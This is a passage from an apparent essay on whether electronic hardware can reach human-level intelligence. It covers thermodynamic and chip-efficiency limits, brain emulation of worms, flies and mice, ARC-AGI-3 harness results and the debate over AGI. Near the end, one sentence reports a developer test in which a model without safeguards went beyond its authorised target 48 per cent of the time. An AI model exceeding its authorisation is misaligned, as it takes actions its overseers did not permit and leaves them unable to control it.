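Thermodynamics gives an upper limit that doesn't depend on how neurons work. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always produces heat. To erase a bit is to set it to 0 whatever it was before. Beforehand it could be in either of two states, and if both are equally likely its entropy is *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Afterwards only one state is possible, so the entropy is zero. The second law of thermodynamics does not let total entropy fall, so the surroundings must gain at least *k* ln 2. At temperature *T*, this takes an amount of heat equal to *T* times the gain. Body temperature is 310 kelvin, so the minimum is:

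*kT* ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit

A brain that uses 20 watts can therefore erase at most 20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹), or about 7 × 10²¹, bits a second. (Sandberg gives 1.6 × 10²², but he puts the limit at body temperature at 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is less than half the correct value.)

If every useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit, the brain performs no more than 7 × 10²¹ of them a second. Carlsmith finds it unlikely that a computer would need more FLOP/s than this kind of limit suggests, although he doesn't consider the method airtight. The limit doesn't cover reversible operations, because they need not erase anything. A computer might also need a great deal of arithmetic to imitate a physical process that uses very little energy. For example, an accurate simulation of water going down a plughole can take a large computer hours.

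How close the brain is to the limit depends on what counts as an operation. Suppose, as Sandberg does for one calculation, that each of 8 × 10¹⁴ synapses does as much computation as a Hodgkin–Huxley model running at 1.2 million FLOP/s. With the correct limit, 20 watts would allow about 8 million erasures per synapse per second, or only about seven for each FLOP. Sandberg also cites a simpler model of neurons in which each spike loses about one bit of information. With one spike per neuron per second, the brain would lose 10¹¹ bits a second, which requires at least 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts. The brain's 20 watts is about 70 billion times that minimum.

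### Cannell and his critics

Cannell argues that the brain, for its size, is within about a factor of ten of the practical limit of energy efficiency. He says Landauer's minimum, about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature, is too low for a real machine because heat would make a switch come out wrong almost half the time. The error rate falls to about 1 per cent at 0.1 electronvolts, and a really dependable bit needs about 1 electronvolt. Wires also use energy, since each tiny segment has to pass the signal on. So do synapses, which Cannell treats as analogue multipliers with a precision of up to 8 bits. To be that precise, a synapse must average over about 100,000 charged particles. He puts the minimum at up to 1 watt for the wiring and 0.1 to 1 watt for the synapses, compared with the roughly 10 watts available to the brain.

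A reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, argues that no law of physics requires any of this extra energy. A dependable bit may need more energy to hold it in place, but a machine could recover most of that energy when it erased the bit. Designers also don't have to use analogue devices for multiplication. Cannell's figures imply about 6,000 electronvolts for one 8-bit analogue multiplication, whereas the thermodynamic minimum for doing it digitally is below 0.32 electronvolts. Moving information doesn't erase it, so a hard drive full of data could drift through space forever without using energy. On Earth, superconductors carry current without resistance at the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

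Cannell answered that he meant conventional computers, in which every switch dissipates its energy, as in brains and all present chips. Machines that recover the energy may never be practical, and almost nobody is working on them. He agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". A prize contest to check his reasoning drew more than a hundred technical comments, and *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* names four winners. One commenter on the results objected that FLOPS and "synaptic ops" are "fundamentally incomparable", because FLOPS describe the performance of a whole computer, while "synaptic ops" are one interpretation of what a small part of a brain does.

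The critics seem right about thermodynamics, and Cannell may well be right about engineering. If he is, designers who want a machine that thinks like a person on 20 watts have little energy to spare and will probably have to build something much like a brain. But the case for human-level AI doesn't depend on running it on 20 watts. Cannell himself expects AI to match the brain, and his argument is mainly about how far beyond it machines could quickly go.

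He also explains why a chip with enough arithmetic would still use far more energy than a brain. A conventional chip keeps its memory some distance from its arithmetic circuits. Suppose a program reads 10¹⁵ bits of synaptic strengths across 3 centimetres of wire, at 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre. Each pass through the simulated brain then takes 3,000 joules, and 100 passes a second take 300 kilowatts. A real synapse stores its strength where it is used, so the brain sends only the neurons' signals over long distances, and there are about 10,000 times fewer of these. Even so, Laydevant and colleagues cite an estimate that the human cortex uses 35 times as much energy on communication as on computation.

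### How much better can silicon get?

Engineers can save energy on moving data by placing memory closer to the arithmetic circuits, and on arithmetic by making switches smaller. Cannell calculated that each switch in a 2021 chip moved a few hundred electrons when one might be enough, and that after allowing for the wires, chips were 10 to 100 times less efficient than they could be. In 2023 Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil (one of the winners of the contest) estimated the maximum efficiency of ordinary chip technology. Adding up the minimum energy for switching, wiring and leakage, they got about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time. A brain at the top of Carlsmith's range, doing the equivalent of 10¹⁷ operations a second on 20 watts, would achieve 5 × 10¹⁵ per joule. On these figures, silicon could eventually come close to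 even that efficiency.

A factor of 200 is between seven and eight doublings, so if efficiency doubled every two to three years, chips would use it up in about 15 to 23 years. Some of the recent gains came from using numbers with fewer bits, which can't continue for long because a number needs at least one bit.

Tim Dettmers, a researcher known for making AI models run on less hardware, thinks the end is much closer. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he bases his case mainly on the physical nature of computation. In a later discussion with the computer scientist Dan Fu, FirstMark's *The End of GPU Scaling?*, he defended the claim that AI chips won't improve meaningfully, citing diminishing returns and the time and energy needed to move data. Dettmers also made one of the highest estimates of the brain's computing power, in 2015. He counted possible computation in the dendrites, the branches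 on which a neuron receives its signals, and arrived at about 10²¹ FLOP/s, which would take half a million B200s to supply.

Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises Fu's answer that programmers leave much of the capacity of present chips unused, and that designing software and hardware together could bring another tenfold gain. Meta reported that its largest Llama 3 training run achieved around 40 per cent of its chips' theoretical speed, so there is some room for improvement. A reader of Dettmers's essay objected that it leaves out analogue hardware such as memristors, components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. Memristors would reduce the need to move weights, but nobody has yet built a large AI system from them.

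Fu's reply concerns a gain that engineers can make only once, so it doesn't refute the claim that hardware progress will end. The effect of a halt depends on which estimate of the brain's computing power is right. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, today's chips can already do the arithmetic needed for human-level performance, even if they never improve. If the figure is 10²¹, matching one person would take a large data centre, and a halt would be a serious obstacle.

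### Does energy make electronic minds impractical?

The physicist Lawrence Krauss was much more pessimistic in 2015. He claimed that a computer with the brain's storage and processing power would need over 10 terawatts, more than half of humanity's power consumption, and that at current rates of improvement computers would take about 120 years to match the brain's efficiency. Sandberg calculated how much computing that power would allow. At an average of 25 billionths of a joule per operation for the computers then in use, 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, which is more than most estimates of the brain's requirement. The energy needed per operation has also fallen steeply. A B200 at full speed uses about 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules for a 16-bit operation, so 4 × 10²⁰ of them a second would take about 180 megawatts. Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about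 440 watts. Real programs need several times more, because they seldom keep a chip fully busy and moving data takes extra energy.

Some philosophers argue that real information processing isn't substrate independent, because it needs energy and the energy it needs depends on the material. They object that Turing's universal machine has no power supply, and that the story of the surgeon who replaces neurons leaves out how the new parts would get their energy. They also point to artificial hearts, which surgeons have implanted since 1982 but still use only as a stopgap, partly because of problems with the power supply.

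This shows that every computer depends on its material in some respects. An abacus the size of a city could in principle run any program, but it would be useless in practice. Substrate independence, as defined earlier, concerns the organisation that gives a system its abilities, and two machines with the same abilities can use very different amounts of energy. The objection succeeds against human-level AI only if the energy would cost more than anyone could pay, and it includes no calculation showing this. The objection's defenders accept that it doesn't make AI impossible.

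The writer Kevin Kelly claimed in 2017 that cost will limit the emulation of human thinking in other media. He thought that only something very like brain tissue could think very much as people do at a reasonable price, and that silicon minds would be unlike ours. A cost limit is plausible for emulation. Chris Eliasmith and Terrence Stewart estimated in 2020 that an artificial neural network the size of a human brain would need half a gigawatt of power on ordinary computers, though they expected special brain-like chips to need far less.

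Sandberg replies that an AI designed from scratch need not use as much energy as an emulation. A person takes about an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, during which the brain, running at 20 watts, uses 72,000 joules. A 100-watt computer that sorted the list in 100 microseconds would use a hundredth of a joule, some seven million times less. Simulating the person sorting the list, neuron by neuron, would take vastly more energy than either. The brain did not evolve to sort lists, however, and it may be more efficient than a computer at other tasks. Sandberg allows that the same mental tasks might be done by "far less or far more efficient systems". The brain shows that human intelligence can run on 20 watts, but this figure is neither a minimum nor a maximum for machines.

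IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion in 1997 by examining enormous numbers of positions on chips designed for the purpose. Laydevant and colleagues use this as an example of a method that suited its hardware but was not especially like a brain.

A machine could be affordable even if it used far more power than a brain. A commenter in the discussion of *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* considers an AI that uses 20 kilowatts, a thousand times as much as a brain. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost 2 dollars an hour, less than most employers in rich countries pay anyone, although the chips would cost more than the power. The commenter adds that the world produces less than 5 terawatts, enough to run at most 250 million such machines. At this level of efficiency, energy would limit the number of machines without preventing anyone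 from building one.

### Training and running

All these figures are for running a system that already works. Training it usually takes far more computation. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many, to train. A computer powerful enough to run a human-level AI may therefore be far too weak to train one.

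Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3 model took 30.84 million chip-hours on chips that draw up to 700 watts, or at most about 22 million kilowatt-hours. A human brain running at 20 watts uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first 20 years. Training the model therefore took at most about as much energy as 6,000 brains use while growing up, and 6,000 people can do more than the model can. This comparison somewhat favors the brain because it leaves out the energy that went into evolving the structure a child is born with. It also leaves out Meta's ability to copy the trained weights as often as it likes. Divided among a million users, the training energy is at most about 22 kilowatt-hours each.

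Running a trained model can take little energy, even compared with the brain. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines. This is 864 joules, or what a brain uses in 43 seconds. A person would often need longer than that to write the same reply, though the figure is Google's own and long tasks take much more energy.

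Developers also have to pay for failed training runs and for the experiments they use to decide what to train. A shortage of electricity or chips would therefore hinder the search for a human-level design well before it hindered running a finished one.

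## What brain simulations and AI systems have shown so far

Engineers have put far more chips and electricity into matching human abilities than into copying brains. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Their results are much more modest than the AI industry's, but bear more directly on premise 2 because they come from running something resembling a real nervous system on a computer.

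### How researchers copy a brain

To copy a brain, researchers first record the activity of its neurons while the animal is alive, often with proteins that glow when a neuron is active. After the animal dies, they preserve the brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from one slice to the next. This gives them a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them. Modellers then turn the map into a program and adjust properties the map leaves out, such as how excitable each neuron is, until the simulated activity resembles the recordings. They test the simulation against recordings they did not use for these adjustments, and connect it to a simulated or robotic body to see whether it behaves like the animal.

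Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word "emulation" for a model that gives the right outputs for the same internal reasons as the brain, at some chosen level of detail. A model that only gives the right outputs is a simulation. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might write convincing new entries, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would contain the memory unless the writer had forgotten it.

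Nobody has yet completed the whole procedure for any animal, or recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any brain individually and at the same time. The best recordings cover about 80 per cent of the brain in young zebrafish and about half the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, and most are too slow to detect single spikes.

### Forty years of work on a worm

Biologists published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, in 1986 after some 15 years of work. They found around 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells. An ordinary home computer is powerful enough to simulate that many neurons, yet nobody has emulated the worm.

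The OpenWorm project, which began in 2011, has produced a simulated worm that crawls. But its signals run only from the neurons to the body, so the worm can't react to its surroundings. The project has not yet reproduced real worms' ability to follow smells, seek a preferred temperature or learn. In BAAIWorm, from 2024, signals also run from the senses to the neurons. It models 136 of the neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and they drive a body with 96 muscles that moves in real time at 30 frames a second. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real one does. Its builders checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings and compared the activity of the whole network with recordings from living worms. The second comparison is limited evidence that the model is accurate, because they had chosen the properties of the synapses to reproduce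 that activity.

The wiring of the worm C. elegans doesn't determine how signals travel through its nervous system. When researchers activated its neurons one at a time and watched the others, measuring more than 23,000 pairs, signals often took routes that people could not have predicted from its wiring diagram. Neurons also release neuropeptides, chemicals that drift beyond the synapse and affect other cells. Biologists have matched 461 pairs of neuropeptides and receptors in the worm, and Zanichelli and colleagues write that no simulation of it includes any of them.

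Another group ignored the biology and trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. To predict about two minutes, the group would need roughly 30 times as much data, or recordings from some 8,400 worms.

All of this suggests that copying requires more than faster computers. A lack of measurements has held up work on the worm, and faster chips would not have supplied them. More encouragingly, up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, and both still behave as worms normally do. A copy may therefore not need every synapse to be right.

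### A simulated fly that finds its food

The fruit fly is a harder case with better data. In October 2024, the FlyWire Consortium completed a connectome of an adult fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses. The same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a very simple model of the brain that correctly predicted many of the neurons that control feeding and grooming. A single graphics chip can run a model of this size.

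In March 2026 the chief executive of Eon Systems, an American start-up, announced that the company had "uploaded a fruit fly". Its video showed a virtual fly walking about, grooming itself and eating banana beside a display of its brain activity. Eon had connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, a program read the activity of a few hand-picked neurons and turned it into a command such as "turn left" or "groom". *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains that the body model could already walk and groom, so a short script with rules such as "if dusty, groom" would have produced much the same video. Eon's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes the fly as still very much a work in progress.

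The biologist Bing Wen Brunton made the same criticism with an experiment. The Transmitter reported that her team connected the worm's connectome to the fly's body and trained this "digital sphinx" until it could control the body. If a worm's wiring can control a fly's body, a realistic-looking fly is poor evidence that the fly's own wiring produces its behavior. Carboncopies, a foundation that supports research on brain emulation, responded to the affair by calling for agreed criteria of success.

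A study from October 2026, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues), comes closer to a proper test. Its model has 172,433 neurons and 35.7 million synapses, and uses a map that also includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026) made the map from a single female, in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*. It appeared in *Nature* that June, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. Minnick and colleagues did not train any part of the model. Other researchers have trained controllers built on a fly's wiring, as in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), but training makes it hard to tell how much the wiring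 contributed.

Every neuron in their model follows the same two equations:

τₘ d*v*/d*t* = *v*₀ − *v* + *g*

τₛ d*g*/d*t* = −*g*

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage, *v*₀ is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and *g* is the input it has recently received. Each incoming spike raises *g* by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse it arrives through, or lowers it if the sender is inhibitory. The input fades with a time constant τₛ of 5 milliseconds, and the voltage returns to rest with a time constant τₘ of 20 milliseconds. If the voltage rises above −45 millivolts, the neuron spikes and resets. With these values, a resting neuron fires when spikes arrive through about 160 excitatory synapses at once. The equations leave out the shape of the cell, its ion channels and all neuropeptides.

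The researchers first stimulated 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew. They defined success for each pathway in advance and ran the same test on a rewired network in which every neuron kept its number of connections but had different partners. Seven pathways passed. For example, sugar made the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire, a bitter taste suppressed it, and an approaching object set off the giant fibre, the neuron that triggers an emergency take-off. (The sugar result isn't fully independent, because Shiu's team had set the strength of a synapse to produce this effect in their own model.) Several of the failures have identifiable causes. The giant fibre couldn't activate the jumping muscle because in a real fly it does so partly through gap junctions, which the map leaves out. When the researchers added a connection by hand, the pathway worked.

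They then put the network in NeuroMechFly's body and released the simulated flies in nine arenas, with a total of 32 odour sources hidden behind walls. The flies reached 95 per cent of the sources. With the rewired network they reached 18 per cent, and a random walk reached about 7 per cent. When the researchers replayed a fly's own leg commands from a slightly rotated starting position, so that it could not respond to what it sensed, it reached 2 per cent. Finding the sources depended on both the real wiring and feedback from the senses.

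This is good evidence that the wiring matters, but the network did less than the score suggests. The researchers wrote the rule that makes the fly turn by comparing the smell on its left and right. The brain supplied that rule with one number, which determines whether the fly turns towards or away from the smell, and how sharply. In one arena with three smell sources, flies without a mushroom body, the region that produces the number, never reached any of them. When the researchers set the number by hand, the same flies reached all three in all 20 runs.

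The simulated mushroom body could learn, which a fixed number can't do. After the researchers paired an odour with a punishment signal that weakens certain synapses, none of the 20 simulated flies approached it, though all had before. At first the flies learned to avoid the odour even if it was absent during the punishment. In the model, any odour activated 68 per cent of the cells that should identify it, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a real fly, and most of these cells stayed active with no odour. The researchers fixed this by reducing the strength of one class of synapse to 15 per cent, and the flies then learned only when odour and punishment came together. So the wiring diagram contained most of a learning circuit, but someone who knew how flies work had to correct it.

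Thompson's evolved circuit stopped working when he copied its connections, which suggested that a wiring diagram might be useless by itself. The fly model suggests that a wiring diagram is quite useful but not sufficient. The known causes of the model's failures are missing measurements and wrong guesses about whether a cell excites or inhibits its neighbours, and I can find nothing among them that a computer would be unable to represent.

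### From a mouse's cortex to a human brain

In November 2025 the University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Japan announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a supercomputer with 158,976 nodes. The model has 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to the Allen Institute, a Seattle research organisation that took part. Each neuron consists of hundreds of compartments, so the model includes some of what happens inside the cell. Simulating one second of activity took up to 32 seconds, GeekWire reports.

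Most of that effort went into modeling neurons in detail. Using much simpler neurons, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a model of the entire mouse brain would need only about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and one or two terabytes of memory. One current AI chip can do the arithmetic, but it would take four to seven to provide enough memory. The Fugaku model's size alone doesn't show how much detail a working brain requires.

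The model also can't be a copy of any particular mouse. The biggest piece of mouse cortex mapped synapse by synapse so far is a cubic millimetre, about 0.2 per cent of the brain, with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, so modellers have to estimate the rest of the wiring from statistics. The model's makers want to use it to study seizures, brain waves and disease, and an approximate cortex may be good enough for that. The Fugaku result matters to the emulation argument because it shows that computers can simulate a mammal's cortex in fine detail at a tolerable speed. It doesn't show whether the simulated cortex could see or find its way through a maze.

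Researchers have also run simulations close to the size of a human brain, with very simple neurons, mainly to test whether the computers could handle them. Brain mapping is much further behind. The largest piece of human brain mapped at this resolution is again about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole, and people have fully checked only 104 of its 16,000 or so neurons. Images of a whole human brain would fill at least 2 zettabytes, or 2 billion terabytes.

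The cost of mapping is falling quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues put it at $16,500 per neuron for the original worm and about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are bigger and harder to trace than a fish's. Another thousandfold reduction would bring the cost down to $8.6 billion, which a government could afford.

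A cheaper map would not solve the problem that stopped the worm modellers. Imaging a dead brain can take as long as necessary, but neurons' activity has to be recorded in a living one, through its tissue and without harming it. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a mammal will remain extremely difficult. They propose learning from worms, fish and flies how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behaviour, and then working out the behaviour of human neurons from structure alone. Nobody has shown that this is possible, and the case for human emulation depends on it more than on any improvement in computers.

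### Learning from what people wrote

A language model belongs to the matching route, but it also copies. Like the model trained on a diary, it learns to reproduce what people write, though it learns from many millions of people. Its success is evidence that electronic hardware can run a program with many of the abilities that produced the text. It doesn't show that a search could find human-level intelligence without human help, because the model depends on human writing. That limitation matters less to whether such intelligence can be *recreated*, since the text exists and engineers are free to use it.

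One worry is that such a system can only recombine what it has read. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar video games designed by the ARC Prize Foundation, tests for this. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do, guess what counts as winning, and plan her moves. The foundation tried the games on about 500 members of the public and reports that humans can solve all of them. This doesn't mean that every participant solved every game, since the baseline for each level comes only from the players who completed it.

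ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that, earlier in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under one set of conditions and 99.9 per cent under another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The conditions differ in the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The other harness also preserves the model's unwritten reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that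 its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored on the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness. OpenAI had complained about the standard conditions before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which Sol finished all six levels with OpenAI's harness, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

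The standard harness is the right one for comparing models from different companies. I think the higher score is a fairer comparison between a model and a person than the critics say, because a person playing the game also remembers what she was thinking a moment ago. The gap between the scores mostly shows how much a result can depend on the setup around the model.

Astra also learned quickly. With the second harness, it used fewer moves than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage here because it thought machines would need far more trial and error. Astra managed this by writing notes on objects, positions and rules in a compressed algebra that it made up as it went along, and using them to plan several moves ahead.

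Results in mathematics are similar. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems that hardly any typical person could solve. But matching a typical person at mathematics was never much of an obstacle to human-level intelligence, and the score is little evidence of whether the same system can do what an ordinary person finds easy.

### Has it already happened?

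In February 2026, seven months before Astra appeared, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in a comment in *Nature* that machines already had general intelligence. As Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California, they began by removing requirements that no human meets, such as being perfect or knowing everything. They also said that a generally intelligent system needn't work the way a brain does. They then set out levels of evidence for intelligence, like those we might use to judge a stranger. The lowest is holding an ordinary conversation, and in a test in March 2025, people took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time. The next includes winning gold medals at olympiads and solving doctorate-level problems in several subjects. They concluded that language models had reached both levels but not the third, which requires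 revolutionary discoveries. Since most people never make such a discovery and we still consider them intelligent, they thought it unfair to hold machines to that standard.

In the comments below Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. He wrote that a big enough table listing a reply to every possible conversation would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. When we credit other people with intelligence, we rely partly on knowing that they produce their answers in much the way we do. Maudlin may be right about the word "intelligent", but his table doesn't affect the question of performance, and his own argument allows that a machine could perform as well as a person without deserving the word.

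Daniel Story's objection is harder to avoid because it accepts Chen and colleagues' own definition, which requires a system to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. Some critics point out that language models have no bodies. Chen and colleagues reply that a brain in a vat would be intelligent too, and that Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent for being unable to move. Story answers that controlling a body is one of the things human minds do, so a mind that couldn't do it might be intelligent without meeting their definition. Another critic, in *Turing cycles* (2026), similarly complains that Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the two were the same.

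Will Conner suggested that general intelligence may require forming new goals when circumstances change and pursuing them flexibly. Chen and colleagues had already argued that an oracle that speaks only when questioned could still be intelligent. That seems true, but most jobs require people to notice problems without being asked, so if the standard is nearly all cognitive tasks, it includes some initiative.

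Astra has strengthened the case but hasn't settled the argument. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but says that it is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games are small and closed, with fixed rules and a definite way to win, while the real world is messy and open-ended. This seems right to me. Someone who takes over an office job has to discover over several weeks which of her predecessor's instructions are out of date and whom to ask about the rest, and no puzzle score shows that a machine can do that. Present systems are far better than a typical person at some cognitive tasks, but the evidence here isn't enough to say that they meet the standard of matching a typical person at nearly all of them.

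### What is still missing, and why

The reason for each remaining gap matters more than its size when judging whether electronic circuitry can recreate human-level intelligence. A gap is evidence against the hardware only if no program running on the same chips could close it.

**Learning from little data.** Elisa Freschi, another commenter on the Daily Nous post, objected that a child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the text that a language model needs. Chen and colleagues had replied that someone who took ten years to become a chess master plays as well as someone who took one. This is a fair reply for skill at chess but less convincing for general intelligence, which includes learning new things. An office worker who needed a thousand examples of each procedure would be bad at the job.

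Astra's results complicate Freschi's objection. Its training used enormous amounts of data, but once trained, it learned the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people did. The weakness is therefore more in the original training than in what the trained system does later. The number of examples needed depends on the learning method, not on the chip's speed. Better hardware could still help indirectly, by making it practical to learn more from each example.

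**Continual learning.** A person who hears a piece of news once may remember it for years. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so what it learns in a conversation is lost unless other software stores it. Park (2026), in *Position*, argues that this is the central obstacle to human-level AI. He compares the training of language models to the way people form habits, by gradual correction over many repetitions. People also have explicit memory, which depends on the hippocampus. The hippocampus records an event after a single exposure, using a small group of neurons so that similar events don't get mixed up. It can later recover the whole memory from one cue, as the word "summer" may bring back a particular beach. Park thinks that long-term planning and symbolic reasoning depend on explicit memory.

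Park could reasonably count Astra's success at planning with symbols on his side, though it looks like a counterexample, because Astra kept written notes, a sort of explicit memory outside the network. Preserving its reasoning between moves as well raised its best score from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent, with no change to the model's weights. Memory of this kind lasts for one game rather than for years, but the improvement came from software. Park also proposes computational requirements for an artificial explicit memory, so he presumably thinks that circuits could have one. Hardware affects the cost, because if a model's weights changed with experience, each user would need a separate copy of whatever had changed, and the memory to hold it.

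**Reliability.** Language models sometimes produce false statements that sound completely confident. Chen and colleagues reply that people have false memories too. One commenter answered that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly which questions she is likely to get wrong, whereas a language model's mistakes are hard to predict. For most work, this difference matters more than the number of errors, because an employer who knows which parts are risky can have someone check them.

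These mistakes come from what the network has or hasn't learned, not from faulty circuits, since the chip multiplies and adds the weights almost perfectly. Models may also do more than anyone asked. In a test that OpenAI designed, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time, while Astra never did. A perfect score on one test written by the developer is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, but the size of the change suggests that training makes a large difference.

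**Physical skill** depends partly on a robot's hardware, much of which isn't electronic. A robot with clumsy fingers can't thread a needle, however good its program is. Researchers can test the body separately by having a person steer the robot by remote control. If the person can load a dishwasher this way, the robot's arms and cameras are good enough for the task, and whatever the robot lacks when it works on its own must be in its control system.

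Energy use matters more for robots than for other AI. A chip that draws 1,000 watts would empty a two-kilowatt-hour battery in two hours, even if the robot never moved. The robot could connect by radio to a chip elsewhere, since a signal takes less than a thousandth of a second to travel 100 kilometres and back, but it would be unable to function wherever the connection failed.

The data are also harder to get. When Minnick and colleagues replayed a simulated fly's leg commands without input from its senses, the fly hardly ever reached its food, because moving well requires constant correction. Written descriptions of loading a dishwasher contain almost none of these corrections. A robot has to learn them by watching and trying, either in the real world, where practice can't be sped up, or in a simulation that models details like wet plates accurately enough.

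## From "possible" to "sooner or later"

Engineers may be able to close every gap between present systems and people, but that doesn't mean they will. Premise 5 of the usual argument is that work will continue until it succeeds, but people have abandoned plenty of projects that might have worked. In 1958, American engineers began Project Orion, a plan for a spacecraft propelled by nuclear explosions. The project ended after a treaty banned nuclear explosions in space and the money ran out, though no one had shown that the idea couldn't work.

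### How small chances add up

Let *p*ₜ be the chance that someone builds human-level AI in year *t*, if nobody has built it before. The chance of failure that year is 1 − *p*ₜ. Failing forever means failing every year, so the chance of eventual success is:

1 − Π(1 − *p*ₜ)

where Π means multiplying over all the years. If the chance is a steady 1 per cent, a century of failure has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and the chance of success within the century is about 63 per cent. Within 500 years it is over 99 per cent. A small chance becomes a near-certainty if people take it often enough, and this is probably what most people who say "sooner or later" have in mind.

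The result is very different if the yearly chance shrinks. Suppose it falls by a tenth each year, from 1 per cent to 0.9, then 0.81 and so on. The chance of eventual success can't exceed the sum of these yearly chances, which is 10 per cent even if they continue forever. The table compares four cases that all start at about 1 per cent.

| Yearly chance of success | Within 100 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|
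| Stays at 1 per cent | 63% | 100% |
| 1/101, then 1/102, then 1/103, and so on | 50% | 100% |
| Falls by a hundredth each year | 47% | 63% |
| Falls by a tenth each year | 9.5% | 9.5% |

As long as no single year makes success certain, eventual success is certain only if the yearly chances add up to infinity. Their sum can be infinite even if the chances shrink every year, as in the second row, although a 99 per cent chance of success then takes 9,900 years. Two people can therefore agree that AI research is getting harder and still disagree about whether it will ever succeed.

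Nobody can measure *p*ₜ, but it is fairly clear what keeps it from falling. Researchers must keep finding ideas that work, someone must fund them, people must want the result, and civilisation must remain able to make chips. Any of these could fail. If the latest advance cost a billion dollars and each new one cost ten times as much as the one before, the fifth new advance would cost 100 trillion dollars, close to a year's world output. Rising costs are a more serious worry because silicon has limited room for improvement.

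Progress that looks unstoppable can also meet an unexpected barrier. A respondent in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments* made this point through a comparison with David Hilbert's hope of mechanising mathematics, which looked much more plausible in 1900 than in 1935, after Gödel had published his theorem. The respondent didn't think that the theorem prevents AI.

The chance of success can also recover after falling. Many researchers gave up on neural networks around 1970, but later researchers returned to the idea when they had the data and computers to use it. Published results seldom disappear, and computing has become much cheaper, so a few bad decades need not lead to a permanent decline.

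### What "absent defeaters" covers

Chalmers holds that people who can do something will do it if they are sufficiently motivated and their circumstances are reasonably favourable. He therefore divides defeaters into two kinds. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources. Motivational defeaters are a lack of desire to build AI, or a desire to stop it, which governments might act on by legal, financial or military means.

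The phrase "absent defeaters" would make the claim empty if a defeater were anything that prevented AI. Chalmers avoids this by counting only what stops people from using a capacity they have. If thousands of well-funded researchers tried for centuries and never found the right program, he would have been wrong. He admits that the line is blurry for resources. If human-level AI turned out to need more electricity than the world could supply, a defender could call the shortage a defeater, and a critic could reply that people never had the capacity to build it.

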